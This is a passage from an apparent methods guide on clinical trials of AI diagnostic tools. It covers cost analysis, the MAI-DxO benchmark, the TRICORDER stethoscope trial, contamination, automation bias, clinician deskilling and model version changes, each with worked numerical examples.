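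Time to CT was more precise but included many irrelevant scans. Of the 13,347 scans, 2,766 took place within 14 days, and the researchers found that no X-ray in the trial had triggered a CT scan after that. If prioritisation had cut waits for the relevant scans by 20%, the overall ratio would still have been about 0.95, which is inside the interval.

Woznitza and colleagues therefore also compared the scans done within 14 days, and the median was 8 days in both arms. But prioritisation can affect who gets an early scan as well as how soon they get it. On prioritisation days, 1,452 of 42,833 patients (3.4%) had a CT scan within 14 days, compared with 1,314 of 44,112 (3.0%) on other days. The ratio is 1.14, with an interval from 1.06 to 1.22 that ignores variation between days. Chance differences between days may explain the difference, or the alerts may have prompted about 176 extra early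 scans. Cancer diagnoses were no more common on prioritisation days, so any extra scans were mainly extra work. Comparing the share of all patients scanned by a fixed day avoids this selection problem because it includes patients who never had a scan.

The AI also gave staff more to check in both arms. Where the software and the final report disagreed, expert reviewers judged 28,133 of the software's findings to be false alarms. Staff said they dismissed most of these quickly, but dismissing all of them at ten seconds each would take 78 hours.

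The primary endpoint should match the claim. If the claim is that patients get a diagnosis sooner, researchers should measure the time to diagnosis and record the intermediate steps to show where delays occur. If the claim is about workload, they should add up clinicians' minutes from the first look at the case to the final decision, including recalls and extra tests.

The LungIMPACT team now wants an AI alert to trigger a CT booking, a clinical review and a specialist referral before the patient goes home. A trial could randomise the alerts and these same-day steps separately, giving four groups. Otherwise researchers could attribute a faster diagnosis to the AI when it came from having a CT slot free.

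## Measuring cost

An AI system can save clinicians time but lead to more tests, so researchers need a common unit, usually money, to combine the two effects. The total depends on which costs they include, whose costs they count and over what period.

### What to include

| Item | What to record | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Licence or per-query price | Invoices, or the amount of text processed and its price | A supplier's discount may end with the trial |
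| Integration with hospital systems | Staff hours and contractors' bills | The bill is much the same for 1,000 patients as for 100,000 |
| Training | Hours of trainers and clinicians | New staff need it again every year |
| Monitoring | Hours spent checking the system, especially after updates | Research staff may do this free during the trial |
| Clinician time | Minutes from the first look at the case to the final decision | Saved minutes may not lower the wage bill |
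| Extra tests | Number of each type in each arm | Tests at another hospital may be missing from the records |
| Treatment of what clinicians find | Operations, drugs and admissions | Treating harmless disease costs money too |
| Savings from disease found earlier | Later treatment in both arms | Most of them arise after the trial has ended |

Suppliers of LLMs usually charge by the token, a fragment of text about as long as a short word. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) calculates a model's cost as input tokens times their price plus output tokens times theirs. At $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a consultation that uses 8,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs $0.02 + $0.02 = $0.04. Prices change quickly, so researchers should report the token counts as well.

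### A saving of 50 cents

Suppose an AI system costs $2 per patient and saves 3 minutes of a clinician's time, worth $4.50 at $90 an hour. It also leads to 10 extra follow-up tests per 1,000 patients at $200 each, or $2 per patient. The net saving is $4.50 − $2 − $2 = $0.50 per patient.

A modest change in any one of these assumptions would wipe out the saving:

| Assumption | In the example | Saving disappears at |
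|---|---|---|
| Price of the AI per patient | $2.00 | $2.50 |
| Time saved | 3 minutes | 2 minutes 40 seconds |
| Value of a clinician's hour | $90 | $80 |
| Extra tests per 1,000 patients | 10 | 12.5 |
| Cost of a test | $200 | $250 |

The number of extra tests is the hardest of these to estimate precisely. If 3.2% of 10,000 patients have a follow-up test without the AI and 4.2% of another 10,000 have one with it, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 5 to 15 extra tests per 1,000 patients. The result could therefore be anything from a saving of $1.55 per patient to a loss of $0.55.

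The $2 price may also leave out the cost of connecting the software to the hospital's records. If that costs $60,000, and the hospital uses the software for three years with 20,000 patients a year, the connection adds $1 per patient. The system would then lose 50 cents per patient. A hospital with more than 40,000 patients a year would still save money.

The $4.50 is a financial saving only if someone uses the time. A hospital that pays fixed salaries has the same wage bill when each consultation is 3 minutes shorter. It gains if clinicians see more patients or work less overtime, which a trial can check by counting appointments and paid hours.

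### Whose costs, and over what period

In the example so far, one hospital pays for everything. Suppose instead that an insurer pays the hospital $250 for each follow-up test, which still costs the hospital $200 to perform, and that each patient who has one loses $80 in earnings.

| Whose costs | Net effect per patient |
|---|---|
| Hospital that pays for the tests itself | Saves $0.50 |
| Hospital that the insurer pays per test | Saves $3.00 |
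| Insurer | Pays $2.50 more |
| Patients | Lose $0.80 |
| Hospital, insurer and patients together | Lose $0.30 |

The hospital with an insurer gains six times as much as the one without, partly at the insurer's expense. If researchers report only that the AI "saves money", they could mean either hospital's gain. They should decide in advance whose costs and savings to count, and if the study is meant to guide a public health service, they should include more than the hospital's.

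The period over which costs are counted matters at least as much. In MASAI, AI support saved about 730 hours of radiologists' time on the Norwegian estimates, after subtracting the extra recall visits. At $90 an hour, that is worth about $1.24 for each woman in the AI-assisted arm, so savings in radiologists' time alone would not cover software priced at $2 per woman.

Treatment costs far more. If treating each of the 65 extra cancers in the AI-assisted arm cost $20,000, the total would be $1.3 million, or about $25 per woman. Some of those cancers would have needed treatment later anyway, perhaps at greater expense, so over twenty years much of the $25 could be offset or even become a saving. Treating any that were overdiagnosed would remain an added cost. A two-year analysis counts treatment for all 65 as extra spending.

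### Relating cost to accuracy

Let Δ*C* be the average cost per patient in the AI-assisted arm minus that in the clinician-only arm, and Δ*E* the corresponding difference in whatever the trial counts as a benefit. The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is

ICER = Δ*C* / Δ*E*.

If the benefit is a correct diagnosis, the ratio is the cost per additional correct diagnosis. In the invented trial from the first section, clinicians with AI found 6 more diseased patients per 1,000 and raised 30 more false alarms. If all 36 extra patients flagged have a $200 test, and the AI's price and time saving are as above, the extra cost per 1,000 patients is $2,000 − $4,500 + $7,200 = $4,700, or about $783 for each additional case found.

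"Correct diagnosis" needs a definition, though. If it includes correctly clearing a healthy person, clinicians were right about 866 patients in 1,000 with AI and 890 without it. On that definition, the AI costs more and produces 24 fewer correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

A health service also cannot use the cost per case found to decide whether to spend its money on diagnosis or on something else, such as hip replacements. To compare such options, economists measure benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in full health counts as 1 and a year in poorer health as less. Suppose earlier treatment costs $3,000 per patient and each of the 6 extra patients gains 0.1 QALY from it. The extra cost becomes $22,700 and the gain 0.6 QALY, so the ICER is about $37,800 per QALY.

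Net monetary benefit puts the same information into a single sum. If *V* is the most that the health service will pay for one QALY, then

net monetary benefit = *V* × Δ*E* − Δ*C*.

With *V* = $50,000, the net benefit is $30,000 − $22,700 = $7,300 per 1,000 patients, or $7.30 per patient, so the AI is worth buying. With *V* = $30,000, there is a net loss of $4.70 per patient.

Net monetary benefit is better for a trial's main cost analysis because the ICER becomes unreliable when the arms are similar. An AI that saves $100 and gains 0.01 QALY has an ICER of −$10,000, and so does one that costs $100 more and loses 0.01 QALY. With *V* = $50,000, their net monetary benefits are +$600 and −$600. The ICER also grows without limit as Δ*E* approaches zero, and investigators expect Δ*E* to be near zero in a non-inferiority trial.

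### Why non-inferior accuracy does not leave only cost to compare

A successful non-inferiority trial rules out a loss of accuracy as large as the margin, but smaller losses remain possible. The result therefore does not by itself justify what economists call cost-minimisation, which treats the arms as equally accurate and picks the cheaper one.

If a trial has 1,005 diseased patients per arm and a sensitivity of 80% in both, the interval for the difference is about 3.5 points either way, so the trial passes a 5-point margin. At 10% prevalence, 3.5 points means 3.5 missed cases per 1,000 patients. If each miss costs $5,000 in lost health and later treatment, the uncertainty about accuracy is worth $17.50 per patient in either direction, compared with the 50-cent saving in the example.

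To be confident that missed cases had not offset those 50 cents, the trial would have to rule out a 0.1-point loss of sensitivity. By the sample-size formula for the margin, this takes about 2.5 million diseased patients per arm. The practical alternative is to include the estimated difference in accuracy, with its interval, in the net monetary benefit instead of setting it to zero.

The Prof. Valmed trial shows how a small loss of accuracy can cancel a saving in time. Physicians with the tool saved 112 seconds per case, worth $2.80 at $90 an hour, but gave 1.7 percentage points fewer correct top diagnoses. If that loss is real, the tool saves money only when each additional wrong diagnosis costs less than $165. At the lower end of the interval, a loss of 13.5 points, the threshold falls to $21.

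### Costing the colonoscopy trials

Estimating the cost-effectiveness of polyp-detection software requires combining detection rates from randomised trials with a model of later outcomes, such as the ten-year simulation by Bretthauer and colleagues.

Suppose the software costs $20 per colonoscopy, a follow-up colonoscopy costs $1,000 and treating a bowel cancer costs $60,000. For 10,000 patients, the software then costs $200,000 and the 635 extra follow-ups cost $635,000, while treating 11 fewer cancers saves $660,000. The net cost is $175,000, or about $15,900 per cancer prevented and $87,500 for each of the two deaths prevented, which many health services would consider good value.

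However, the software saves about $1.3 million at one end of the interval for cancers (35 fewer) and costs $1.9 million at the other (17 more). The central estimate also depends on the simulation's disputed link between detection and cancer.

The case weakens a little further because the software is paid for immediately, while the savings come later. Economists usually discount future sums, and at 3% a year, $60,000 saved eight years from now counts as about $47,400 today.

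### Why costs need larger samples than accuracy

A diagnosis is either right or wrong, which limits how much one patient can change the result, but a patient's costs have no upper limit. Suppose that of every 1,000 patients, 950 cost $100 each, 45 cost $1,000 each and 5 have complications costing $20,000 each. The average is $240, but the standard deviation is about $1,413, nearly six times as much.

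To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference δ between two averages, each arm needs about

*n* = 2 × 7.85 × (standard deviation)² / δ²

patients. Detecting a 10% fall in cost, or $24, takes about 54,000 patients per arm, more than five times the 10,050 that a 5-point margin on sensitivity required at 10% prevalence. Detecting a saving of 50 cents would take about 125 million.

In a small trial, the result depends on a few expensive patients. With 500 patients per arm, one additional complication raises that arm's average cost by $40, or 17%. As with reading times, using logarithms or medians can hide this effect. The median cost here is $100 whether 5 or 50 in 1,000 patients have complications.

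Analysts therefore compare arithmetic means and often calculate the confidence interval by bootstrapping. They randomly resample patients from each arm, with replacement, calculate the difference in mean cost, and repeat this thousands of times. The middle 95% of these differences forms the 95% confidence interval. If the trial randomised clinicians, analysts have to resample clinicians together with all their patients. Bootstrapping does not require costs to be normally distributed, but it cannot account for the cost of complications if none occurred in the trial.

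Researchers can get more precision by limiting the main analysis to costs that the AI could plausibly affect, as long as they fix the list beforehand. They should also publish quantities, such as tests, minutes and admissions, separately from prices, so that other hospitals can apply their own prices.

### Antibiotic spending in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised clinicians in 16 Kenyan clinics to work with or without advice from an LLM. Using the LLM cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics averaged $3.71 per patient with the LLM and $3.85 without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, spending was $0.15 lower with the LLM (interval 0.04 to 0.25).

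After subtracting the price of the model, the saving is about $0.11 per patient, with an interval from roughly zero to $0.21. The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, and spending on almost every other type of medicine was similar in the two arms, so the antibiotic result may partly reflect selecting the category that differed. They suggest that clinicians with the LLM may have prescribed cheaper antibiotics. This is a real saving only if the cheaper drugs worked as well, and the trial's estimate for correct antibiotic use among patients with fever is too imprecise to settle that question (odds ratio 0.86, interval 0.48 to 1.55).

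Agweyu and colleagues call the result a positive signal but caution that the picture may change "once the total cost of ownership is calculated". The clinics screened 17,626 patients for the trial in 12 weeks, or roughly 75,000 a year. A saving of $0.11 per patient would come to about $8,000 a year for the whole network, which would have to cover integration, training, monitoring and updates.

Longer consultations could also offset the saving of $0.11 per patient. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both arms, but a comparison of the two distributions suggested that consultations with the LLM took up to a minute longer. One extra minute per patient would outweigh the saving if a clinician's time costs more than $6.60 an hour.

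The interval for antibiotic costs is narrow because few patients have very expensive antibiotics. Adding hospital care would widen it considerably. Seventeen patients in the control arm and 14 in the intervention arm died or went to hospital, a difference that chance could easily produce. If each event cost $500, that difference would be worth $0.32 per patient, twice the antibiotic saving.

### Prices in simulated cases

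In Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, one language model plays a panel of five doctors, including one whose job is to veto expensive tests that would reveal little. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Science* published the peer-reviewed version in October 2026.

Each case starts with a few sentences about the patient. The system or a physician then asks questions and orders tests one step at a time. A second language model holds the full case and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test the original patient never had, this model makes up a plausible result.

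Nori and colleagues charged $300 for each round of questions, which they counted as a visit. They used another language model to translate each test into US billing codes, then looked up the codes in one large American health system's 2023 price list. Other benchmarks set prices differently. *Diagnosing Before the Answer* (2026), on emergency chest pain, uses US Medicare prices and acknowledges that the absolute costs do not transfer to other health systems. In *GraphDx* (2026), a language model told to act as a billing expert estimates the price of each test.

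The 2025 results, with OpenAI's o3 as the underlying model, were:

| | Correct | Cost per case | Cost per correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 | $14,900 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 | $10,000 |
| MAI-DxO, with a budget | 79.9% | $2,396 | $3,000 |
| MAI-DxO, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 | $5,800 |
| MAI-DxO, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 | $8,400 |

The last column is an average, which makes the most accurate version look fairly cheap. That version costs $4,788 more per case than the budgeted version and gets 5.6 more cases right in every 100. A buyer choosing between the two would need to know that each additional correct diagnosis costs about $85,500.

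According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), MAI-DxO solved 83% of the cases in the *Science* version. Physicians solved 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. Microsoft estimated the cost of diagnosis at a half or a third of that of existing systems.

These figures are useful for comparing AI systems with one another, since all of them face the same price list, but they cannot replace a cost endpoint in a trial. The benchmark includes no healthy patients, so the figures leave out the cost of following up false alarms, which decided the 50-cent example. They also include costs only up to the diagnosis, whether or not it is correct. The physicians were wrong in four cases out of five, and the simulation added no cost for those errors, whereas real patients with a wrong diagnosis come back, have more tests or receive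 the wrong treatment. This probably understates the physicians' costs. However, the comparison is also unfair to the physicians, because they were generalists who could not refer patients to specialists. The simulation compares AI with physicians, so it gives no estimate of what physicians would spend if they had the AI. Nori and colleagues describe their costs as first-order approximations. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

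With ordinary patients, however, AI plans can cost more than physicians' plans. Stanford Health Policy's *Comparative Cost of Care Recommended by LLMs vs. Treating Physicians* (2026) describes a study in which 24 AI systems wrote plans for 200 real outpatient and emergency visits. At Medicare rates, the tests and referrals in the AI plans cost an average of $314 per visit, against $97 in the physicians' plans. In two-thirds of the visits the physician had ordered no tests, and every AI system recommended some. Telling the systems to consider cost narrowed the gap but did not close it. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) likewise found that most language models recommended unnecessary care more often than physicians did.

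These too are recommendations, so their cost depends on how many of them clinicians follow. If clinicians accepted only 2% of the extra $217 per visit, the cost of a visit would rise by $4.34, nearly as much as the 3 saved minutes were worth.

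## Problems in running and analysing the trial

A trial's sample size and non-inferiority margin are based on the assumptions that clinicians in the AI-assisted arm use the AI, that clinicians in the other arm do not, and that the AI does not change during the trial. Each of these assumptions can fail.

### Low use: the AI stethoscope trial

The TRICORDER trial randomised general practices in the UK to have an AI stethoscope or to carry on as usual. The stethoscope, made by Eko Health, records heart sounds and electrical signals for 15 seconds, and algorithms then look for signs of heart failure, atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. Under the plan described in *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2025), doctors would use the device whenever they saw fit, and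 one of the two main endpoints was the rate of new heart failure diagnoses in patients' records.

According to Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, 96 practices with 701,933 patients had the device and 109 practices with 851,242 patients did not. *The Lancet* published the results in 2026. The statistician Thomas Lumley quotes them in StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026):

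| New diagnoses | All patients, by randomised arm | Patients examined with the device against matched controls |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.94 (0.86–1.02) | 2.33 (1.28–4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | No significant difference | 3.45 (2.24–5.32) |
| Valve disease | No significant difference | 1.92 (1.09–3.40) |

The figures are ratios of diagnosis rates with 95% intervals. Medcalf, in *AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions*, reports 1,342 heart failure diagnoses with the device and 1,984 without, or 1.9 and 2.3 per 1,000 patients. The unadjusted ratio is 0.82, so the published 0.94 presumably adjusts for differences between the practices.

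Doctors examined 12,725 patients with the AI stethoscope, only 1.8% of those registered at practices that had it, according to the British Heart Foundation's *AI stethoscope can detect three heart conditions in 15 seconds*. After 12 months, 70% of those practices had stopped using it or used it infrequently.

The device may well increase detection a little when doctors use it, but probably by less than the comparison of users implies. A doubling is hard to reconcile with the randomised result. Suppose the device multiplies heart failure diagnoses by *R* among the patients examined with it and has no effect on anyone else. The ratio for the whole arm is then 1 + *s*(*R* − 1), where *s* is the share of the arm's diagnoses that would have come from the examined patients without the device. If *R* is 2.33, a ratio no higher than 1.02 requires *s* to be at most 1.5%. But the examined patients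 were 1.8% of the total and had symptoms such as breathlessness, so they should have supplied far more than 1.5% of the diagnoses. If *R* is 1.28, the bottom of its interval, *s* could be as high as 7%, which is more believable.

The doubling more likely arose because doctors used the device when they were worried about a patient's heart, whereas the matched controls needed only to have had one face-to-face consultation. The researchers could also link records for only about half of the examined patients. Florian Klinglmueller, a commenter on Lumley's post, added that the examined patients were older and more often had high blood pressure and kidney disease, differences that matching may not fully correct.

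Lumley mainly criticises how the results were presented. The trial had already finished by August 2025, but the researchers reported only the comparison of users at a cardiology conference that month, and the BBC and the *Guardian* covered it as a success. Lumley credits the researchers and *The Lancet* with putting the randomised result first in the paper, but gives no such credit to the journal's announcement, which said the stethoscopes "show promise". Eko Health quoted the senior investigator as saying that the findings affirm AI can "improve population-level outcomes", although the comparison of whole populations had found no improvement.

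Researchers can spot low use early if they track the share of practices with low use, not just the average. Kelshiker and colleagues planned to step in after six months if practices averaged fewer than five recordings a month. But 12,725 patients across 96 practices over 12 months is an average of 11 per practice per month, so the average stayed above the threshold while most practices were giving up on the tool. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that five practices made 34% of the recordings. A trigger based on the share of practices below five recordings a month would have been much more sensitive.

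Enrolling more patients can compensate for low use of the AI, but the number needed rises steeply. If a share *u* of clinicians uses the AI, the uplift shrinks to *u* times its full size and the required sample grows by a factor of 1/*u*². At 30% use, the trial needs about 11 times as many patients. It is usually better to remove the extra steps needed to use the AI. Doctors in TRICORDER had to use a separate phone app and enter results by hand. In EAGLE, an American trial described in *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, the AI analysed heart tracings during routine care and clinicians received the result. New diagnoses of a weak heart rose from 1.6% to 2.1% of patients, according to *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care*.

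### Contamination of the clinician-only arm

Contamination occurs when clinicians in the clinician-only arm get help that the protocol forbids, for example by using a similar chatbot or asking a colleague who has the AI. Suppose the AI raises correct diagnoses from 70% to 80%, and 20% of the clinician-only arm uses it. That arm then averages 72%, so the measured improvement is 8 points instead of 10, and the trial needs 1.56 times as many patients for the same power. If, in addition, only 60% of the AI-assisted arm uses the AI, the improvement falls to 4 points.

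Contamination mostly makes a superiority trial less likely to show a benefit, but in a non-inferiority trial it can harm patients by making a worse AI look acceptable. Suppose the AI lowers sensitivity from 80% to 75%. This loss equals the 5-point margin, so the trial should find the AI non-inferior only 2.5% of the time. If 20% of patients in the clinician-only arm are diagnosed with the AI's help, that arm's average sensitivity falls to 79%. The apparent loss is then 4 points, and the chance of wrongly finding the AI non-inferior rises above 2.5%.

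| Diseased patients per arm | Chance of wrongly passing, no contamination | With 20% contamination |
|---|---|---|
| 1,005 | 2.5% | 8% |
| 4,020 | 2.5% | 19% |

The larger trial does worse because it measures the diluted loss more precisely. Planners who expect 20% contamination can reduce the margin in proportion, from 5 points to 4, which raises the required sample from 1,005 to about 1,570 diseased patients per arm.

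Improvement in the clinician-only arm during the trial may be a sign of contamination, though practice or easier cases can have the same effect. Records of what clinicians opened on study computers are better evidence, but they don't cover personal phones. Researchers can also ask after each case which resources the clinician used. A neutral question about all resources, including books and colleagues, will probably get more honest answers than one about the banned chatbot.

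### Automation bias: when the advice is wrong

A 2025 trial by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, measured how wrong AI advice affects physicians trained to evaluate it critically. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training that included this skill. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ordinary resources. One group received unaltered recommendations, while the other received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

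| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted loss of 14.4 percentage points in correct top diagnoses is an average over six cases, and ChatGPT's advice contained errors in only three of them. If the errors did no harm in the other three cases, the loss in the cases with errors was about 29 points. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the flawed advice was probably larger.

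Both groups had AI advice, so the trial measured how much AI errors harmed performance, not whether clinicians did better with AI than alone. Half of the cases contained a planted error, far more than a hospital would accept from a product. If errors this persuasive occurred in 10% of cases, scores would be about 3 points lower than with perfect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* treats the evidence as a signal for further research, partly because no group worked without AI.

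A trial that reports only overall accuracy hides these losses inside a net gain. The following invented results show 1,000 cases in each arm:

| | Cases | Correct without AI | Correct with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 900 | 630 | 720 | +90 |
| AI is wrong | 100 | 60 | 30 | −30 |
| Total | 1,000 | 690 | 750 | +60 |

The uplift is 6 points, but at least 30 patients whom clinicians would have diagnosed correctly received a wrong diagnosis. The number of such patients determines how well the result applies at other hospitals. If the AI is wrong in 250 of 1,000 cases at another hospital, perhaps because the scanners are older, and clinicians respond to it in the same way, 75 correct diagnoses are gained and 75 are lost, so the uplift is zero. A planner could not predict this from the 6-point average alone.

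To build such a table, researchers can run the AI silently on cases in the clinician-only arm, then compare the arms separately for cases the AI got right and cases it got wrong. This works for software that reads a scan, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the clinician types. In chatbot trials, researchers can instead ask clinicians for a provisional diagnosis before the chatbot opens and count the correct ones they later abandon. Committing to a diagnosis may change how clinicians use the advice, so it is sensible to ask in only a random subset of cases.

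Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. The 72 trained physicians could consult ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light based on the average rating from three LLMs of different families. That group scored significantly higher. However, the trial contained unusually many errors for the traffic light to catch, and in practice the light would also put some clinicians off good advice. A hospital that wants such a warning should include it in the AI-assisted arm from the start, because the warning changes what the trial tests.

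### Skill loss and what it does to the control arm

Clinicians who get used to AI may become worse without it. The best-known evidence is a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised by Zhou (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*. Four centres introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 as part of a trial, and after that, whether a colonoscopy used AI depended on its date. Budzyń and colleagues compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% to 22.4%.

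The study was observational, so something other than the software may have caused the drop. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 after, counting those done with AI, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months. They may only have changed their habits. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes during the study. Zhou notes that the paper omits withdrawal times (how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel on the way out) and leaves unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI were randomly assigned to go without it.

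Differences in the patients' recorded characteristics do not seem to explain the drop, because adjusting for them moved the odds ratio slightly further from 1, from 0.73 to 0.69. Unrecorded differences could still explain it.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, before they had the AI software, while they had it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

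| Doctors | Before | With AI | After | Odds ratio, after against before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% | 1.03 (0.79–1.34) |
| More than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

Pedersen and colleagues found no loss of skill and no lasting gain, but their interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. It is therefore still unclear whether skill loss of this size occurs.

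The possibility of skill loss matters for any trial in which the clinicians working alone normally use AI. Budzyń and two colleagues suggested that skill loss in control groups may have exaggerated the benefit of AI in randomised trials. They were replying to letters about their study, including one by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. The pooled gain in adenoma detection across 44 trials was 8 percentage points. If every control arm had lost 6 points, as in the Polish study, only 2 points of that gain would remain. Nobody has shown that this happened, and Zhou thinks the idea is hard to support without checking whether the control doctors in each trial had used the software.

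If clinicians lose skill through regular use of the AI, non-inferiority is easier to show when they serve as the control group. Suppose sensitivity is 80% for clinicians who have never used the AI, 76% for regular users working without it, and 75% for regular users working with it. Compared with clinicians who have never used the AI, the AI-assisted procedure is 5 points worse, and a trial with a 5-point margin would show non-inferiority 2.5% of the time. Compared with regular users working without the AI, it is only 1 point worse, and a trial with the same margin and 1,005 diseased patients per arm would show non-inferiority about 55% of the time.

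The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital without AI needs a comparison with clinicians who have never used it, while a hospital that may switch its AI off needs a comparison with its own regular users working alone. The protocol should therefore record each clinician's past use of similar tools, and the analysis should check whether the clinician-only arm gets worse over time. If clinicians have the AI for some patients and not others, as in the Polish centres, randomising clinicians instead would keep the control group unexposed. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, which could also let a hospital keep measuring unaided skill after the trial.

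### When the model changes

Suppliers update AI systems faster than researchers finish trials. Qazi's group used GPT-4o in 2025 and GPT-5.1 in its next trial. The Norwegian colonoscopy study ran from November 2021 to June 2025 with version 2 of its software. TRICORDER's protocol instead allowed the researchers to give practices the latest hardware and software partway through if results were disappointing.

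Freezing the AI version ties the result to one identifiable system, which is better when the trial is meant to support approval or purchase. Researchers should get the supplier's written agreement to the freeze, because an online model can change without notice. If the supplier will not agree, researchers can log the version used for every case and estimate the uplift separately before and after any change, using control patients from the same months. If the change comes halfway through, each confidence interval will be about 1.4 times as wide as that for the whole trial. The log should also record faults, such as the software error in the Kenyan trial of LLM advice.

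A later model that is more accurate on its own may still improve clinicians' accuracy less. In the invented table above, the AI was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases and the net gain was 60 correct diagnoses. Suppose an update reduces the errors to 80. If clinicians respond as before, they gain 92 correct diagnoses and lose 24, a net gain of 68. But if they trust the AI more and check it less, so that wrong advice lowers their accuracy by 45 percentage points instead of 30, they lose 36 and the net gain falls to 56.

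A trial result carries over best to a new model that has the same task, inputs and way of presenting its answer. Even then, it is worth running both models on the trial's cases and examining every case where they disagree, since two models with equal scores can fail on different patients. Researchers can then show a small group of clinicians the new model's mistakes, mixed with correct answers, to see how many of the mistakes they accept. Changing from a list of diagnoses to an open conversation alters what the clinician does, so it calls for a new trial.

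### Unblinded clinicians, changed endpoints and selected subgroups

Clinicians nearly always know whether they have the AI. In TRICORDER, the practices with the device also had a training session and a report every six months on how many patients with positive results they had referred or treated. If detection had risen, the training and reports might have been the reason, rather than the device. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving the clinician-only arm the same teaching about the disease and the same kind of feedback.

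Unblinded clinicians can also influence the endpoint. TRICORDER's primary outcome was a count of diagnoses entered by doctors who knew which arm they were in. Klinglmueller objected that this count is a poor measure of diagnostic performance because doctors can raise it by suspecting disease in more people, and Lumley agreed that a measure of diagnostic accuracy would probably have been a better primary outcome. Two-thirds of the people the device flagged for heart failure did not have it. If clinicians cannot be blinded, the people who establish the final diagnosis should still not know which arm each patient was in.

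Readers can find a changed endpoint by comparing the published paper with the dated entries in the trial register. PROTEUS, for example, changed an endpoint more than six months after enrolment began. A change is sometimes justified, but researchers should date it, explain who had seen which data by then, and report the old endpoint alongside the new one.

The common mistake in subgroup analysis is to conclude that two groups differ because the effect is significant in one and not in the other. Suppose uplift is 6 points among junior clinicians (interval 1 to 11) and 4 points among seniors (−1 to 9). Only the first is significant, but the difference between them is 2 points, with an interval from −5 to 9, which is not a good reason to buy the AI for juniors only. The Norwegian colonoscopy study did find evidence that the groups differed. The odds ratio for finding a polyp with AI was 1.43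 among less experienced doctors and 0.92 among experienced ones. The ratio of the two is 1.55, with an interval from about 1.13 to 2.14, which excludes 1, and the researchers had planned to analyse the two groups separately.

### A protocol checklist

SPIRIT-AI lists what the protocol of a trial of AI should contain, and CONSORT-AI lists what the final report should contain. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trials of artificial intelligence interventions* (2021) introduces both. They extend the general SPIRIT and CONSORT checklists, which were both updated in 2025. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report how clinicians actually delivered the treatment and what other care each group received, which covers low use of the AI and contamination between groups. The AI extensions still date from 2020, so planners should use them together with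 the 2025 checklists.

The first eight rows of the table follow the AI extensions, and the rest cover problems that those extensions leave mostly to the planner. The examples are from an invented trial of a chatbot in a clinic.

| The protocol should state | Example |
|---|---|
| Who will use the AI, for what, and at which point in care | Doctors, after taking the history and before ordering tests |
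| Existing evidence for the AI | Accuracy on 500 past cases from another hospital |
| The version, and what happens if it changes | Frozen for 12 months; if the supplier withdraws it, a separate analysis for each version |
| Which patients and which data are eligible | Adults with a new complaint and notes in English |
| How staff handle poor or missing data | The doctor proceeds without the AI, and the patient stays in the analysis |
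| What the clinic needs to run it, including training | A link to the records system and one hour of training |
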